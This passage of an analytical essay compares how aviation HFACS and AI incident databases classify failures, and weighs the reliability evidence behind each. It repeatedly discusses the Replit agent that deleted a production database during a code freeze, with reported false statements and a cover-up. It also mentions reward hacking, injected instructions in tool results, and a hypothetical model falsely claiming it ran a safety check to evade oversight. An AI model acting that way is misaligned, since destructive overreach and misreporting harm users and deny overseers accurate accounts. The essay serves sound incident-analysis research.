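The coders had little trouble recognising bad weather but struggled to tell skill-based errors from decision errors, which are roughly Reason's slips and mistakes. On one statement, 66 per cent chose decision error and 31 per cent chose skill-based error. On another, 40 per cent chose decision error, 22 per cent a supervisory violation and 14 per cent an exceptional violation, so some trained coders saw a misjudgement where others saw a breach of the rules. Deciding whether an AI assistant's failure is a capability error or misalignment involves a similar choice.

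These figures come from an easy version of the task, because the coders read causal factors of about a sentence each rather than accident reports. One factor described a captain who "chose to continue fishing despite the severe weather predictions", and the word "chose" already rules out a slip. Ergai had also tried the statements on ten students and reworded the ones that gave the most trouble. Still, the agreement lasted when 59 of the coders repeated the exercise two weeks later, with an alpha of 0.80 for levels and 0.66 for categories.

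Researchers other than the developers have also reported moderate to good agreement. Li and Harris (2005), in *HFACS analysis of ROC air force aviation accidents*, studied 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force between 1978 and 2002. Kappa ranged from 0.44 to 0.83 across 18 categories. According to Ergai, an instructor pilot and an aviation psychologist independently coded more than 1,762 causal factors. The sample is large, but agreement between two specialists is a poor guide to how well a larger group of ordinary users would agree.

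### Agreement on causes that did not apply

O'Connor (2008), in *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, suggested testing a scheme with the people who will use it instead of with pairs of specially trained raters. The US military's version, DoD-HFACS, has 147 detailed codes ("nanocodes") beneath the categories. O'Connor gave it to 123 naval aviators who were training as safety officers and had spent two hours practising with it. Fifty-eight read about an aeroplane accident and 65 about a helicopter accident, and each marked the codes they thought applied.

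O'Connor scored agreement on each code by comparing the spread of the answers with the spread that coin tosses would give. If a share p of the coders select a code, the score is roughly

(2p − 1)²

The score is 0 when the coders split evenly and 1 when they all select the code or all reject it. O'Connor counted 0.6 as substantial agreement, which requires about 89 per cent of the coders to make the same choice. Among the codes that most coders rejected, 72 per cent reached this standard in the aeroplane case and 88 per cent in the helicopter case. None of the 17 codes that at least half of the coders selected (seven in one case and ten in the other) reached it.

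Coders can often reject codes easily. O'Connor notes that if weather, technology and illness clearly played no part, a coder can discard 35 codes at once. The score also understates agreement on the codes that people select. "Checklist error" scored only 0.16, although 41 of the 58 aviators picked it from a list of 147. The score compares their agreement with coin tosses, which are a poor model of choosing from such a list.

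A comparison with two expert psychologists is more troubling. The experts selected 21 codes for the aeroplane accident, and the aviators agreed with them significantly more often than chance on only six. This test again sets chance at 50 per cent, but some of the gaps are large whatever the baseline. For example, the experts saw widespread rule-breaking, though only 14 per cent of the aviators did. O'Connor suspected that overlapping definitions caused the disagreement. The definition of complacency includes "an attitude of overconfidence", but overconfidence is also a separate code.

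Raters still often disagreed about which codes applied when they had richer evidence or worked in teams. O'Connor, Walliser and Philips (2010), in *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, had 22 officers classify information from an interview with someone involved in an incident. Agreement reached 50 per cent on 84.4 per cent of the codes that the officers did not select, but on only 22.5 per cent of those they did. O'Connor and Walker (2011), in *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, came closer to a real inquiry by dividing 204 students into 30 mock investigation boards and giving each board the evidence from one of two accidents. The corresponding figures were 91.0 and 14.6 per cent.

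An overall score can hide this pattern. The 22 officers had a high mean kappa of 0.75, but according to Ergai, the study used a "free" kappa, which does not adjust for how rarely coders select each code. The score therefore rises when coders agree that an irrelevant code is irrelevant.

An Australian version of HFACS also gave poor results. In a study by Olsen and Shorrock, which Ergai summarises, 11 military air traffic controllers used it to code two incident reports and had to find the causal factors themselves. They reached 40 per cent agreement on categories and 20 per cent on finer codes, whereas Ergai's coders reached 69 per cent on categories. Four people also recoded five reports 4 to 20 months later and matched their own earlier categories only 36 to 46 per cent of the time.

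Olsen's later study, *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, suggests that the extra work of finding the causal factors is not the whole explanation. Olsen picked out the factors from 14 reports in advance, but four controllers and three human factors specialists, who had trained themselves from a workbook, still reached only about 35 per cent agreement on categories. The specialists did no better than the controllers.

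These conflicting results led to a public dispute. Burnham (2017), writing from the US Air Force Safety Center, complained that Cohen and colleagues had listed O'Connor's three studies as reliable based on their overall scores. By Burnham's count, only six of the 14 papers specifically examined agreement between coders, and five of those found HFACS unreliable. Shappell replied that "nanocodes are not HFACS" but additions by its users. This is a fair defence of the original 19 categories against O'Connor's results, but not against Olsen's. The Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in October 2015, according to Burnham because DoD-HFACS was unreliable.

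### Whether the coding prevented accidents

Shappell and Wiegmann used HFACS data to support a US naval campaign against rule-breaking. Their slides cover 178 Navy and Marine Corps mishaps from 1991 to 1999, and violations contributed to 55 of them, or 31 per cent. The yearly share of mishaps involving violations showed no significant trend up to 1997. The proposed remedy was professionalism, accountability and enforcement of the rules. The slides extend the chart to 1999 but include no test of whether anything changed.

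Even a clear drop would be hard to interpret, because the chart shows the share of mishaps that involved violations rather than the rate of such mishaps per flight hour. If violations contribute to 12 mishaps out of 40 one year and 12 out of 60 the next, the share falls from 30 to 20 per cent even though the number stays the same. The mix of errors was changing, since the share of mishaps with skill-based errors rose significantly over the same period. Investigators who knew about the campaign may also have changed what they called a violation. There was no comparison group to help separate these possibilities.

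Small numbers make simple comparisons even weaker. According to Navy Times' *Navy safety boss grapples with '14 spike in aviation mishaps* (2015), the Navy's most serious accidents with crewed aircraft rose from four in fiscal 2013 to 14 in fiscal 2014. A safety campaign that began after fiscal 2014 could have looked effective just because accidents fell back toward their earlier level.

A better comparison comes from the Naval Strike and Air Warfare Center, the Navy's centre for advanced air wing operations. After a spike in serious accidents in 1998, the centre reviewed past mishaps with HFACS and adopted a broad plan to reduce them. *Carrier air wing mishap reduction using a human factors classification system* (Belland, Olsen and Lawry, 2010) compares the ten years before and after the plan. The rate of serious mishaps per flight hour fell by 84 per cent at the centre and by 21 per cent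 in the rest of the fleet, where the fall was not statistically significant. The centre's rate therefore fell by about 80 per cent relative to the fleet's (0.16/0.79 ≈ 0.20).

The fleet comparison controls for improvements that all of naval aviation shared. However, the centre acted because of a spike, so some of the later improvement may be regression to the mean, the tendency for more ordinary years to follow an unusually bad one. The comparison also does not separate the effect of HFACS from that of the rest of the plan, which applied general risk management. Experienced pilots who reviewed the same accidents without a coding scheme might have proposed similar measures.

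Coding is also useless if nobody acts on the results. In Navy Times' *Naval aviation trying to fix flawed safety culture*, Rear Admiral Chris Murray, who took over the Naval Safety Center in 2014, described an organisation that was "great at investigating things" but had been "basically frozen in time for about 30 years". He said some commanders had put safety surveys away instead of fixing the problems. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Coast Guard have nevertheless kept the codes in their accident reporting systems, according to Rivero (2024), *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*.

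### Relabelling and hindsight

In *Disinheriting Fitts and Jones '47*, Sidney Dekker argues that the field should stop classifying errors and punishing individuals, and should study how people create safety as well as how it breaks down. He objects that classification renames an error without explaining it, which would remain a problem even if coders agreed perfectly. If a pilot lands too fast, the label "decision error" does not explain why the approach looked safe from the cockpit. In Ergai's summary of Dekker's view, the upper levels of HFACS only move the error from the operator to someone higher up the organisation. In the Replit case, the label "failed to correct a known problem" would give investigators another party to blame, but they would still have to find out why leaving the agent's access in place had seemed reasonable.

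Hindsight can make a label seem like an explanation. An investigator who knows how an accident ended can pick out the warning that mattered and may struggle to see how anyone missed it. Dekker (2002) therefore asks investigators to reconstruct how people's actions made sense to them at the time, instead of judging them by what everyone learned later. This is difficult with some HFACS categories because they already contain a judgement. A coder needs a standard of adequate supervision to call supervision inadequate, and hindsight can raise that standard, just as it makes specification gaps easy to find. Differing standards may be one reason for the low alpha of 0.51 in that category.

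Dekker also argues, in *Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners*, that error counts create "an illusion of rationality and control". The link between the number of errors and the level of safety is an assumption. One crew may make ten small errors and catch them all, while another makes a single error and crashes.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats an accident as a failure of control instead of sorting errors. In her method, the analyst begins with the hazard and the constraint that should have prevented it, such as "nothing may change the live database during a freeze". The analyst then draws the control structure, which shows who or what can give commands and what feedback each controller receives. For each controller, the analyst asks what it did, what picture of the system it was working from and why its action seemed appropriate. Finally,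 the analyst looks for weaknesses in the whole structure, such as poor communication between its parts.

In the Replit case, an analyst would ask why nothing enforced the freeze and why the platform had not made it clear to Lemkin that the database was shared. The analyst could answer both questions without deciding whether the agent had slipped, misjudged the situation or disobeyed. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* argues for this approach in general, on the grounds that engineers can take a jumbo jet apart and study the pieces, but once people interact with it, the system becomes complex and can only sensibly be analysed as a whole.

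Leveson's method works well for choosing barriers but less well for deciding whether to retrain a model. If a model has a misaligned disposition, every other customer still uses a model with that disposition after one company improves its controls. The method also produces a long account rather than a classification label. Analysts may disagree about how to draw the control structure, much as coders disagree about how to classify an error.

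### What counts can reveal

The military claims more for HFACS than the evidence supports. The Department of Defense's *DoD HFACS Version 7.0* lists among the scheme's benefits that it "gets to the 'Why'" of an accident. Dekker's argument is more convincing, because a code can direct an investigator to a question, but the investigator still has to answer it. Two naval officers, Mussulman and White, make a more modest case in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, recommending it partly as a way to decide where to direct training and prevention.

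An inquiry into one accident cannot show that a kind of error is becoming more common. Shappell and Wiegmann could show this for skill-based errors because they had nine years of naval mishaps coded with one scheme. Counts can also give reason to question what people in the organisation expect. The thesis *A human systems integration perspective to evaluating Naval Aviation mishaps* reports that skill-based errors and poor coordination, communication or planning were the leading causes of naval mishaps from 2000 to 2008. Aircrews surveyed in 2008 expected future accidents to come from workload, lack of proficiency, complacency and burnout. The counts do not prove the aircrews wrong, because an exhausted crew may make more skill-based errors, and a botched landing is easier to see in the record than burnout.

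A count also depends on what investigators looked for. Skill-based errors, which are only one kind of unsafe act, appeared in 53 per cent of the 178 naval mishaps. Ergai cites a study of Norwegian offshore accidents that put only 4 per cent at the level of unsafe acts and 74 per cent at the organisational level. The industries differ, but investigators' habits probably explain part of the gap. Ergai notes that accident reports often neglect the upper levels of HFACS, which makes organisational causes look rare.

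More data will not correct consistent mislabelling, which distorts estimates for rare causes the most. Suppose misalignment causes 5 of every 100 AI failures. Coders recognise four of those five, but they also apply the label to a tenth of the other 95. They report misalignment in 4 + 9.5 = 13.5 failures, almost three times the true number, and about 70 per cent of the failures they label as misalignment have other causes. If coders keep making errors at the same rates, a rise in the count may still reflect a real increase, so counts are safer for comparing one year with the next than for estimating how common a cause is.

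### Lessons for classifying AI failures

An AI scheme should have few categories, but a short list does not guarantee that coders will agree. The four HFACS levels work well partly because they record where something went wrong, which is often clear from a report. Infrastructure faults and attacks may be as easy to code when a server log or a hostile message survives. Decoding accidents and capability errors are more like skill-based errors and decision errors, where Ergai's trained coders did badly even with clean statements. Coders who cannot separate such causes should be able to use a broader label, such as "arose in the model", instead of guessing. Detailed codes can still serve as examples within a category, which is how Shappell describes nanocodes, but counts of each code would be unreliable.

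Training probably helps coders agree, although the evidence is indirect. O'Connor points out that studies with acceptable agreement gave coders 10 or 16 hours of instruction, compared with two hours for the naval aviators. Those studies also used fewer codes and different material, so training may not explain the whole difference in agreement.

Coders who agree at the end of training may agree less in practice. Cotter and Yesilbas (2018), in *An Attribute Agreement Method for HFACS Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment*, trained and tested three instructor pilots, then had them code 347 Air Force accident reports. Agreement among the three was 72 per cent in the final training test but 53 per cent in a random sample of the coded reports. In that sample, each pilot's self-agreement was between 79 and 93 per cent, so the pilots seem to have applied the codes in stable but different ways. Coders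 of AI failures should therefore compare difficult cases throughout a project and record how they settled them. If a language model does the coding, high agreement between two of its runs may show only that the model is consistent, because two runs are closer to one pilot coding twice than to two pilots.

Coders also need the original records. Someone who writes in a summary that an agent "ignored" an instruction has already made the hardest judgment for the coders, as did whoever wrote "chose" in the statement about the fishing captain. A fair test of an AI scheme would give coders raw logs and measure separately how well they find the relevant events and how well they label them. To limit hindsight bias, coders could see only what was in the model's context when it acted and record a provisional label before learning how much damage followed. AI developers can store that context exactly,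 whereas accident investigators have to reconstruct what a pilot knew.

Agreement among coders would still not show that their labels are right. O'Connor had no certain answer to check the aviators' codes against and relied on the consensus of two experts. AI researchers can do better by deliberately introducing the cause of a failure and checking whether coders identify it.

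## What AI incident databases record about causes

Most entries in public AI incident databases summarise news stories, and reporters can often find out what an assistant did but seldom why. People who classify aviation accidents, by contrast, usually have an investigator's report to work from. Several schemes still label AI incidents by cause. They identify failures that an attacker provoked or a user wanted reasonably well, but the remaining failures are harder to sort. Few schemes have a category for failures caused by chance in how the model samples words, or by a bad disposition acquired in training.

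### How the databases gather incidents

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident, which they define as "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, counted more than 750 incidents and 3,000 supporting reports. The word "alleged" matters because the evidence behind an entry is usually an incomplete account by a third party.

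The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also relies on public submissions and manual review. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has automated this work. Its monitor takes events with AI-related tags from the news service Event Registry. Since November 2024, language models have sorted these into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The models work from a summary of each event, so any judgement in the summary's wording carries over into the classification.

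News coverage distorts the mix of causes that incident databases record. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that databases built on news over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English. Developers also have little reason to publicise their own faults. A server bug that an engineer repairs overnight is less likely to make the news than a faked video of a politician. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported only 38.3 per cent of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. Companies hold those monitoring records, so infrastructure faults may be much more common than the public databases suggest.

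Entries also vary in how many cases they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 entries for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Counting entries rather than cases discards evidence about causes, because a failure that recurs thousands of times is unlikely to be a decoding accident. The database can group repeats as "variants" of a known incident, but Paeth and colleagues define a variant as one that shares the original's causes, so an editor would have to know the cause before grouping the repeats.

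### Coding harms and coding causes

Sidhu and colleagues distinguish schemes that classify an incident's harm from those that classify its cause. The best-known harm scheme comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Its coders record whether a harm is tangible, such as an injury or a financial loss, and whether it has occurred or might still occur. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page, an AI harm must have a victim and a direct link to an AI system. A coder can establish both without knowing why the system behaved as it did.

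The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has both a harm scheme and a causal scheme. Sidhu and colleagues count its domain taxonomy as the harm scheme. That taxonomy has seven broad areas, such as misinformation and privacy, and 24 subdomains. The causal taxonomy covers who or what caused a risk, whether the outcome was intended and when it occurred. The other main causal scheme, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), covers technical causes.

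The AI Incident Database hosts all of these schemes, but their contributors are responsible for them, according to its *List of taxonomies*. Of more than 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues found that 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels. In 2026, Sidhu and colleagues reported that nobody had applied any scheme to the whole database. A tally of causes therefore describes only the incidents that someone has labeled, which may not resemble the others.

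### Known and potential causes in GMF

GMF is the most serious attempt to infer technical causes from news reports. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (2023), describe how an annotator works backwards from what is public:

1. The annotator identifies the system's goal, such as translation, from the news reports.
2. The annotator looks up earlier incidents with the same goal and uses them, along with expert knowledge, to infer the technology.
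3. The annotator looks up incidents with similar technology and infers the likely failure causes.
4. The annotator links each label to a passage in the reports and marks it "known" (nearly certain) or "potential" (less certain but still likely).

In one worked example, a Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The annotators inferred two causes, "distributional bias" and "limited training data", from news reports that mentioned neural networks and the difficulty of Arabic dialects, and from earlier cases of faulty translation in the database. Both causes are plausible, but nobody had examined the system. One news report gave "a software malfunction" as the cause, and if a bug was responsible, the earlier cases of biased translation would have misled the annotators.

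Pittaras and McGregor tried the method on 41 incidents and found that 48.68 per cent of the labels were known and the rest were potential. The first figure overstates how often causes were known, because it also covers goals and technologies. Each incident received an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 technologies and 3.78 failure causes, which makes about 304 labels in all, 148 of them known. Pittaras and McGregor describe goals as "nearly always known". If all 49 or so goal labels were known, only about 39 per cent of the other labels were (99 of 255). The share for causes alone is probably lower still, since outsiders can often find out what technology a system uses.

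The average of 3.78 causes per incident has two possible explanations. Some failures have several causes, as Reason argued about accidents, and annotators who cannot tell which of four causes operated may list all four. The "potential" label covers both a cause that contributed alongside others and one that may have played no part. Annotating an incident also takes only three to five minutes once the necessary labels exist, which is enough time for an informed guess but not for an investigation.

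Even so, the known and potential labels are GMF's best feature because they let readers discard the guesses. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page also makes the uncertainty clear by describing the results as "likely technical causal factors".

### MIT's causal labels

MIT's causal taxonomy is simpler, and a language model can apply it to thousands of reports. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives totals for 988 incidents.

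| Variable | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Entity (the main cause) | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
| Timing | After deployment 958, before deployment 22, other 8 |

The incidents labelled both "AI" and "intentional" are unlikely to all be cases of misalignment. There are at least 127 of them, because at most 289 of the 416 intentional incidents could have a human or "other" as their main cause. MIT defines an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, without specifying whose goal it is, and its example is a system that people programmed to act deceptively. The most common purpose of the systems in MIT's incident tracker is generating deepfake videos. If a fraudster uses such a system, a coder could reasonably record AI as the main cause and label the incident "intentional" because of the fraudster's intent.

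The timing variable also helps little, because MIT codes when the risk occurs. A bad disposition forms during training but usually does harm after release. Nearly every incident therefore gets the same label, whether it began with training, a server bug or an attacker's message.

This lopsidedness makes the labels look more reliable than they are. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared labels from eight language models with a final set agreed on by two experts, who had each coded the same ten incidents. All eight models matched the agreed causal labels more often than the two experts had matched each other. However, the study scored causal labels by exact matches and did not correct for chance. Two coders who assigned timing labels at random, in the proportions shown in the table, would agree about 94 per cent of the time (0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.94). The AI Incident Database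 advises readers to treat patterns in the machine-assigned labels as illustrative.

The closest match to misalignment is subdomain 7.1 of MIT's domain taxonomy, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", although the taxonomy mainly classifies harms. The subdomain's definition mentions reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Subdomain 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness", covers systems that fail to perform reliably. Of the 261 incidents in domain 7, 253 are in 7.3. The remaining eight are split among the other four subdomains, so at most eight are in 7.1.

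Misalignment may rarely cause public incidents, or news reports may almost never contain evidence of a model's goals, leaving labellers to fall back on the vaguer category. The totals fit both explanations, so a low count in category 7.1 is poor evidence that misalignment is rare.

### Failure modes in 499 generative AI incidents

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed hand-coded study. It covers 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and leaves out the OECD's monitor because that collects incidents automatically. Two researchers trained on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately and settled their disagreements by discussion. They could assign each incident more than one of 14 failure modes. The most common was malicious use, with 198 incidents, followed by problems with how developers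 collected and used data (86) and undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI (80).

Many of these incidents are not failures of an assistant. If a fraudster asks for a cloned voice and gets a good one, the system has done what its user intended, though perhaps not what its developer intended. The remedy is to control who can use the system and for what. Failure modes that match the causes of assistant failures are less common.

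| Cause | Closest failure mode, with number of incidents |
|---|---|
| Decoding accident | None |
| Infrastructure fault | Failure to comply with contextual norms (36) |
| Learned disposition | None |
| Specification gap | Unanticipated use (6) |
| Adversarial induction | Lack of robustness against adversarial prompting (19) |
| Capability error | Hallucination (56), failure of commonsense reasoning (2) |

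Some of these matches are loose. Li and colleagues define a failure to comply with contextual norms as a failure to meet users' expectations, and one of their examples is gibberish. A software bug caused the gibberish that ChatGPT produced in 2024, but this scheme would put that gibberish in the same category as parroting the user, which could easily be a learned habit.

"Hallucination", stating something false as if it were fact, also describes an output, or in Hollnagel's terms a phenotype. An assistant may invent a court case because it does not know the real ones, because training rewarded confident answers, or because it produced one unlikely word and continued from there. The invented case would count among the 56 whichever of these was the cause.

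There is no category for bad dispositions that a model acquired in training. "Poor quality training data" (25 incidents) comes closest, since biased data can produce a biased model, but it leaves out dispositions that arise later, when graders reward the wrong behaviour. Li and colleagues call their analysis "strictly correlative" and say that incident reports generally do not allow causal inference.

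*How Does AI Fail Us?* (Zhan, Sun and Miranda, 2023) derives six failure modes, including "value misalignment", from 466 incidents reported between 2013 and 2023. Adding such a category is easier than applying it, because coders need evidence that a system favoured the wrong outcome rather than failing to achieve the right one, and news reports seldom provide that evidence.

### Attackers and agents

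An attack is easier to identify because it often leaves behind a hostile message or web page. The Agent Incident Registry of Kumar and colleagues, which runs to September 2026, is built around this distinction. Each of its 487 records belongs to one of four classes.

| Class | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
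| Vulnerability that someone disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Failures without an adversary make up 19 per cent of the records, but they account for 87 of the 184 cases of real harm, or 47 per cent. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading these figures as rates, because the registry reflects what people publish. Security researchers publish many demonstrations, and the registry's largest source is a single research site. Still, agents clearly also do harm when no one attacks them.

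The registry defines a safety failure by the absence of an attacker, so the class combines the other five causes. An agent that misread a folder name and one that had learned to disregard restrictions would both count as safety failures, and the records do not contain enough detail to tell them apart. Sources for 390 of the 487 records do not show how any safeguards performed, and the registry lists the agent's level of tool access as unknown in every case.

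Kumar and colleagues distinguish between an agent that acted, an AI system that was the target, and a person who acted on an AI's output. Which of these applies has to be settled before asking about an agent's motives or skill, but it is debatable in 113 records, almost a quarter of the total. No second coder has independently labeled the other records. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

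Kumar and colleagues' most useful result comes from a comparison with InjecAgent, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. InjecAgent combines 17 tools with 62 attacks to make 1,054 test cases. Every case puts an attacker's instruction in a tool's response, so none tests how an agent behaves when it isn't under attack. They also matched the tests to the 12 kinds of system in the registry and found that they covered only three: coding agents, browser agents and office assistants.

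An agent could therefore pass all 1,054 InjecAgent tests and still wipe a database during a code freeze. InjecAgent is designed to test how agents handle attacks, so a developer who relied on it alone would learn nothing about the kind of failure in those 92 records. Kumar and colleagues suggest testing for such failures by varying the agent's workload, permissions, starting state and chances of recovery, with no hostile text.

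### Agreement on harms and failure modes

Few incident studies measure how well independent coders agree on causes. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did so in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. They coded 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. Two researchers independently coded a random sample of 150, and the study measured their agreement before they discussed their codes.

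| Judgement | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Harm category | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.73 |
| Failure mode | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.67 |
| Whether to flag a plausible worst case | Cohen's kappa | 0.58 |

The coders agreed somewhat better on harms than on failure modes, but the gap of 0.06 is small for a sample of 150, so it is only weak evidence that causes are harder to code. Both alphas fall in or at the edge of the range that supports only tentative conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues treat every finding that depends on failure modes as provisional. Ergai's trained safety professionals achieved the same figure for HFACS categories as these coders did for failure modes.

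Harms can also be hard to code. The two experts in MIT's pilot reached a weighted kappa of only 0.31 on how severe the harms were, which is poor agreement for a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. Coders may find it easier to name a harm than to judge how severe it is.

Jiao and colleagues report that agreement on failure modes was lowest on the boundary between breaches of contextual norms and breaches of regulations or governance rules, and on the boundary between improper and malicious use. The first two categories hold 398 and 227 incidents, almost half the collection. Distinguishing improper from malicious use depends on what a person intended.

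Neither boundary depends much on what happens inside a model. The coders assigned failure modes from the model behaviour and technical failures group to only 196 of the 1,331 incidents, and most of those were for poor reliability. They did not have to decide whether a model lacked skill or favoured the wrong outcome. Agreement on that decision may therefore be lower than the alpha of 0.67, especially since judging people's intentions was already one of the hardest parts of the task.

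Requiring a single label per incident also hides causes. At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues coded the failure mode as poor reliability, because they choose the cause closest to the harm. Yet they attribute the incident's severity to the school's procedure, which had no step for a person to check the alarm before an armed response. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* warns that remedies aimed only at models could neglect this kind of problem. Li and colleagues avoid the limits of a single label by recording every failure mode that applies, so their counts add up to more than the number of incidents.

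### The Replit deletion under each scheme

The Replit agent's deletion of a production database during a code freeze shows how little each scheme establishes about an incident's cause. The AI Incident Database lists the deletion as *Incident 1152*, with only MIT's labels, which a machine assigned. In the table below, "inferred" marks a coding that follows from a scheme's definitions and the public facts.

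| Scheme | Coding | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | "Malfunction and misuse", with economic or property harm and reputational harm | What malfunctioned, and who misused it |
| CSET (inferred) | Tangible harm that occurred | Why the agent acted |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Lack of capability or robustness | Whether the agent favoured an outcome its user did not want |
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Whether the cause was chance, ignorance or a habit from training |
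| GMF (inferred) | Known goal and technology, potential causes only | Which of the potential causes operated |
| Li and colleagues (inferred) | Hallucination for the false statements, no clear code for the deletion | Whether the agent lacked facts or had learned to invent them |
| Agent Incident Registry | Semi-autonomous; safety failure (inferred) | Which of the five causes other than an attack applies |

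The schemes agree on the outcome and on the absence of an attacker, neither of which is seriously disputed. Their wording on other points can mislead. The OECD's machine-written explanation uses "malfunction" to show that the event meets the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires harm from an AI system's development, use or malfunction. The word does not identify a fault. "Misuse" is an even odder label, because Lemkin was using the agent for its advertised purpose.

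MIT's label of "Lack of capability or robustness" (subdomain 7.3) is the only one that appears to classify the incident as an honest error rather than misalignment. But the agent's conduct also fits part of the definition of subdomain 7.1, which includes systems that act in conflict with their users' goals. Some of the news stories attached to the entry describe a cover-up, which would support 7.1 if true, while the chief executive's remark about missing documentation supports 7.3. The entry doesn't show how this evidence affected the model's classification, and anyone using MIT's labels to count misalignment incidents would leave this one out without knowing whether they should.

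The database's search for similar cases does not help much. An editor has linked the deletion to a July 2025 case in which Google's Gemini command-line tool reportedly deleted a user's files after misinterpreting a sequence of commands. The comparison is sensible, though the two may have different causes. The automatic search, which compares the text of entries, suggests a security robot that fell into a fountain and YouTube's mistaken ban of a chess channel.

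### When the law needs a cause

Researchers can leave an incident's cause undecided, but some laws on AI incidents require a decision. Those laws differ in how much detail about cause they require. The definitions below were in force or enacted by mid-2026, when Sidhu and colleagues compared them.

California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the most advanced models, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve physical harm or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. New York's amended RAISE Act adopts the same definition.

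To apply the fourth category, a developer has to interpret the model's behaviour. Suppose a model reports finishing a safety check that it never ran. If it lost track of its work, the false claim is a capability error. If it had learned that such claims help it avoid oversight, the claim looks much more like deception in the legal sense. The wording could be identical in both cases. A developer that calls the event a glitch may conclude that it has nothing to report, so it has an incentive to prefer that diagnosis when the evidence is unclear.

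Developers have little time to investigate an incident before they must report it. SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a qualifying incident to the California Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires public disclosure, so the public databases may never receive the cases in which someone had to decide whether a model was deceptive.

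The European Union's AI Act avoids most of this difficulty. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of several harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

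A provider must report disrupted infrastructure within two days, a death within ten days and other cases within 15 days. It has to connect the AI system to the harm, but it does not have to determine whether the cause was an unlucky random sample, a server bug or a misaligned disposition.

The European definition is therefore easier to apply consistently, but it excludes near misses. If a model deceived its developer and someone caught the deception before it caused harm, the event would not be a serious incident in the EU but could be reportable in California. The Replit deletion would fall outside California's fourth category whatever its cause, because the agent misled a customer rather than the developer of a frontier model and posed no catastrophic risk. In the EU, the loss of data might count as serious harm to property, but the duty to report covers only certain systems, mainly those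 the Act classes as high-risk, which would not normally include a coding assistant.

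## What transcripts of agent runs reveal about causes

Incident databases depend mostly on news stories, but the company that runs an agent often has a much better source: the transcript, a step-by-step record of what the agent received and did. People and programs that read transcripts can often find roughly where a run went wrong. They have more trouble finding out why, because the most direct evidence of the agent's aims is text the model itself wrote.

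A complete transcript includes the text the model received at each step, any reasoning it wrote before acting, its tool calls and their results, and its final output. It leaves out the model's weights, the training that set them and the state of the servers. These omissions make some causes harder to identify than others. An attacker's message usually appears in the inputs, and a reader can look for a specification gap by comparing the instructions with the situation the agent faced. But an infrastructure fault may look like an error by the model. A single transcript also cannot show whether the failure would recur, because it records only one of the outputs the model could have randomly produced at each step.

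### A human-factors framework for agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods such as HFACS to AI agents and describes a chain of three kinds of cause.

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools) | Users reward agreeable answers over correct ones |
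| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | A web page contains hidden instructions |
| Cognitive errors | Observation, understanding, decision-making and the execution of actions | An agent overlooks an error message |

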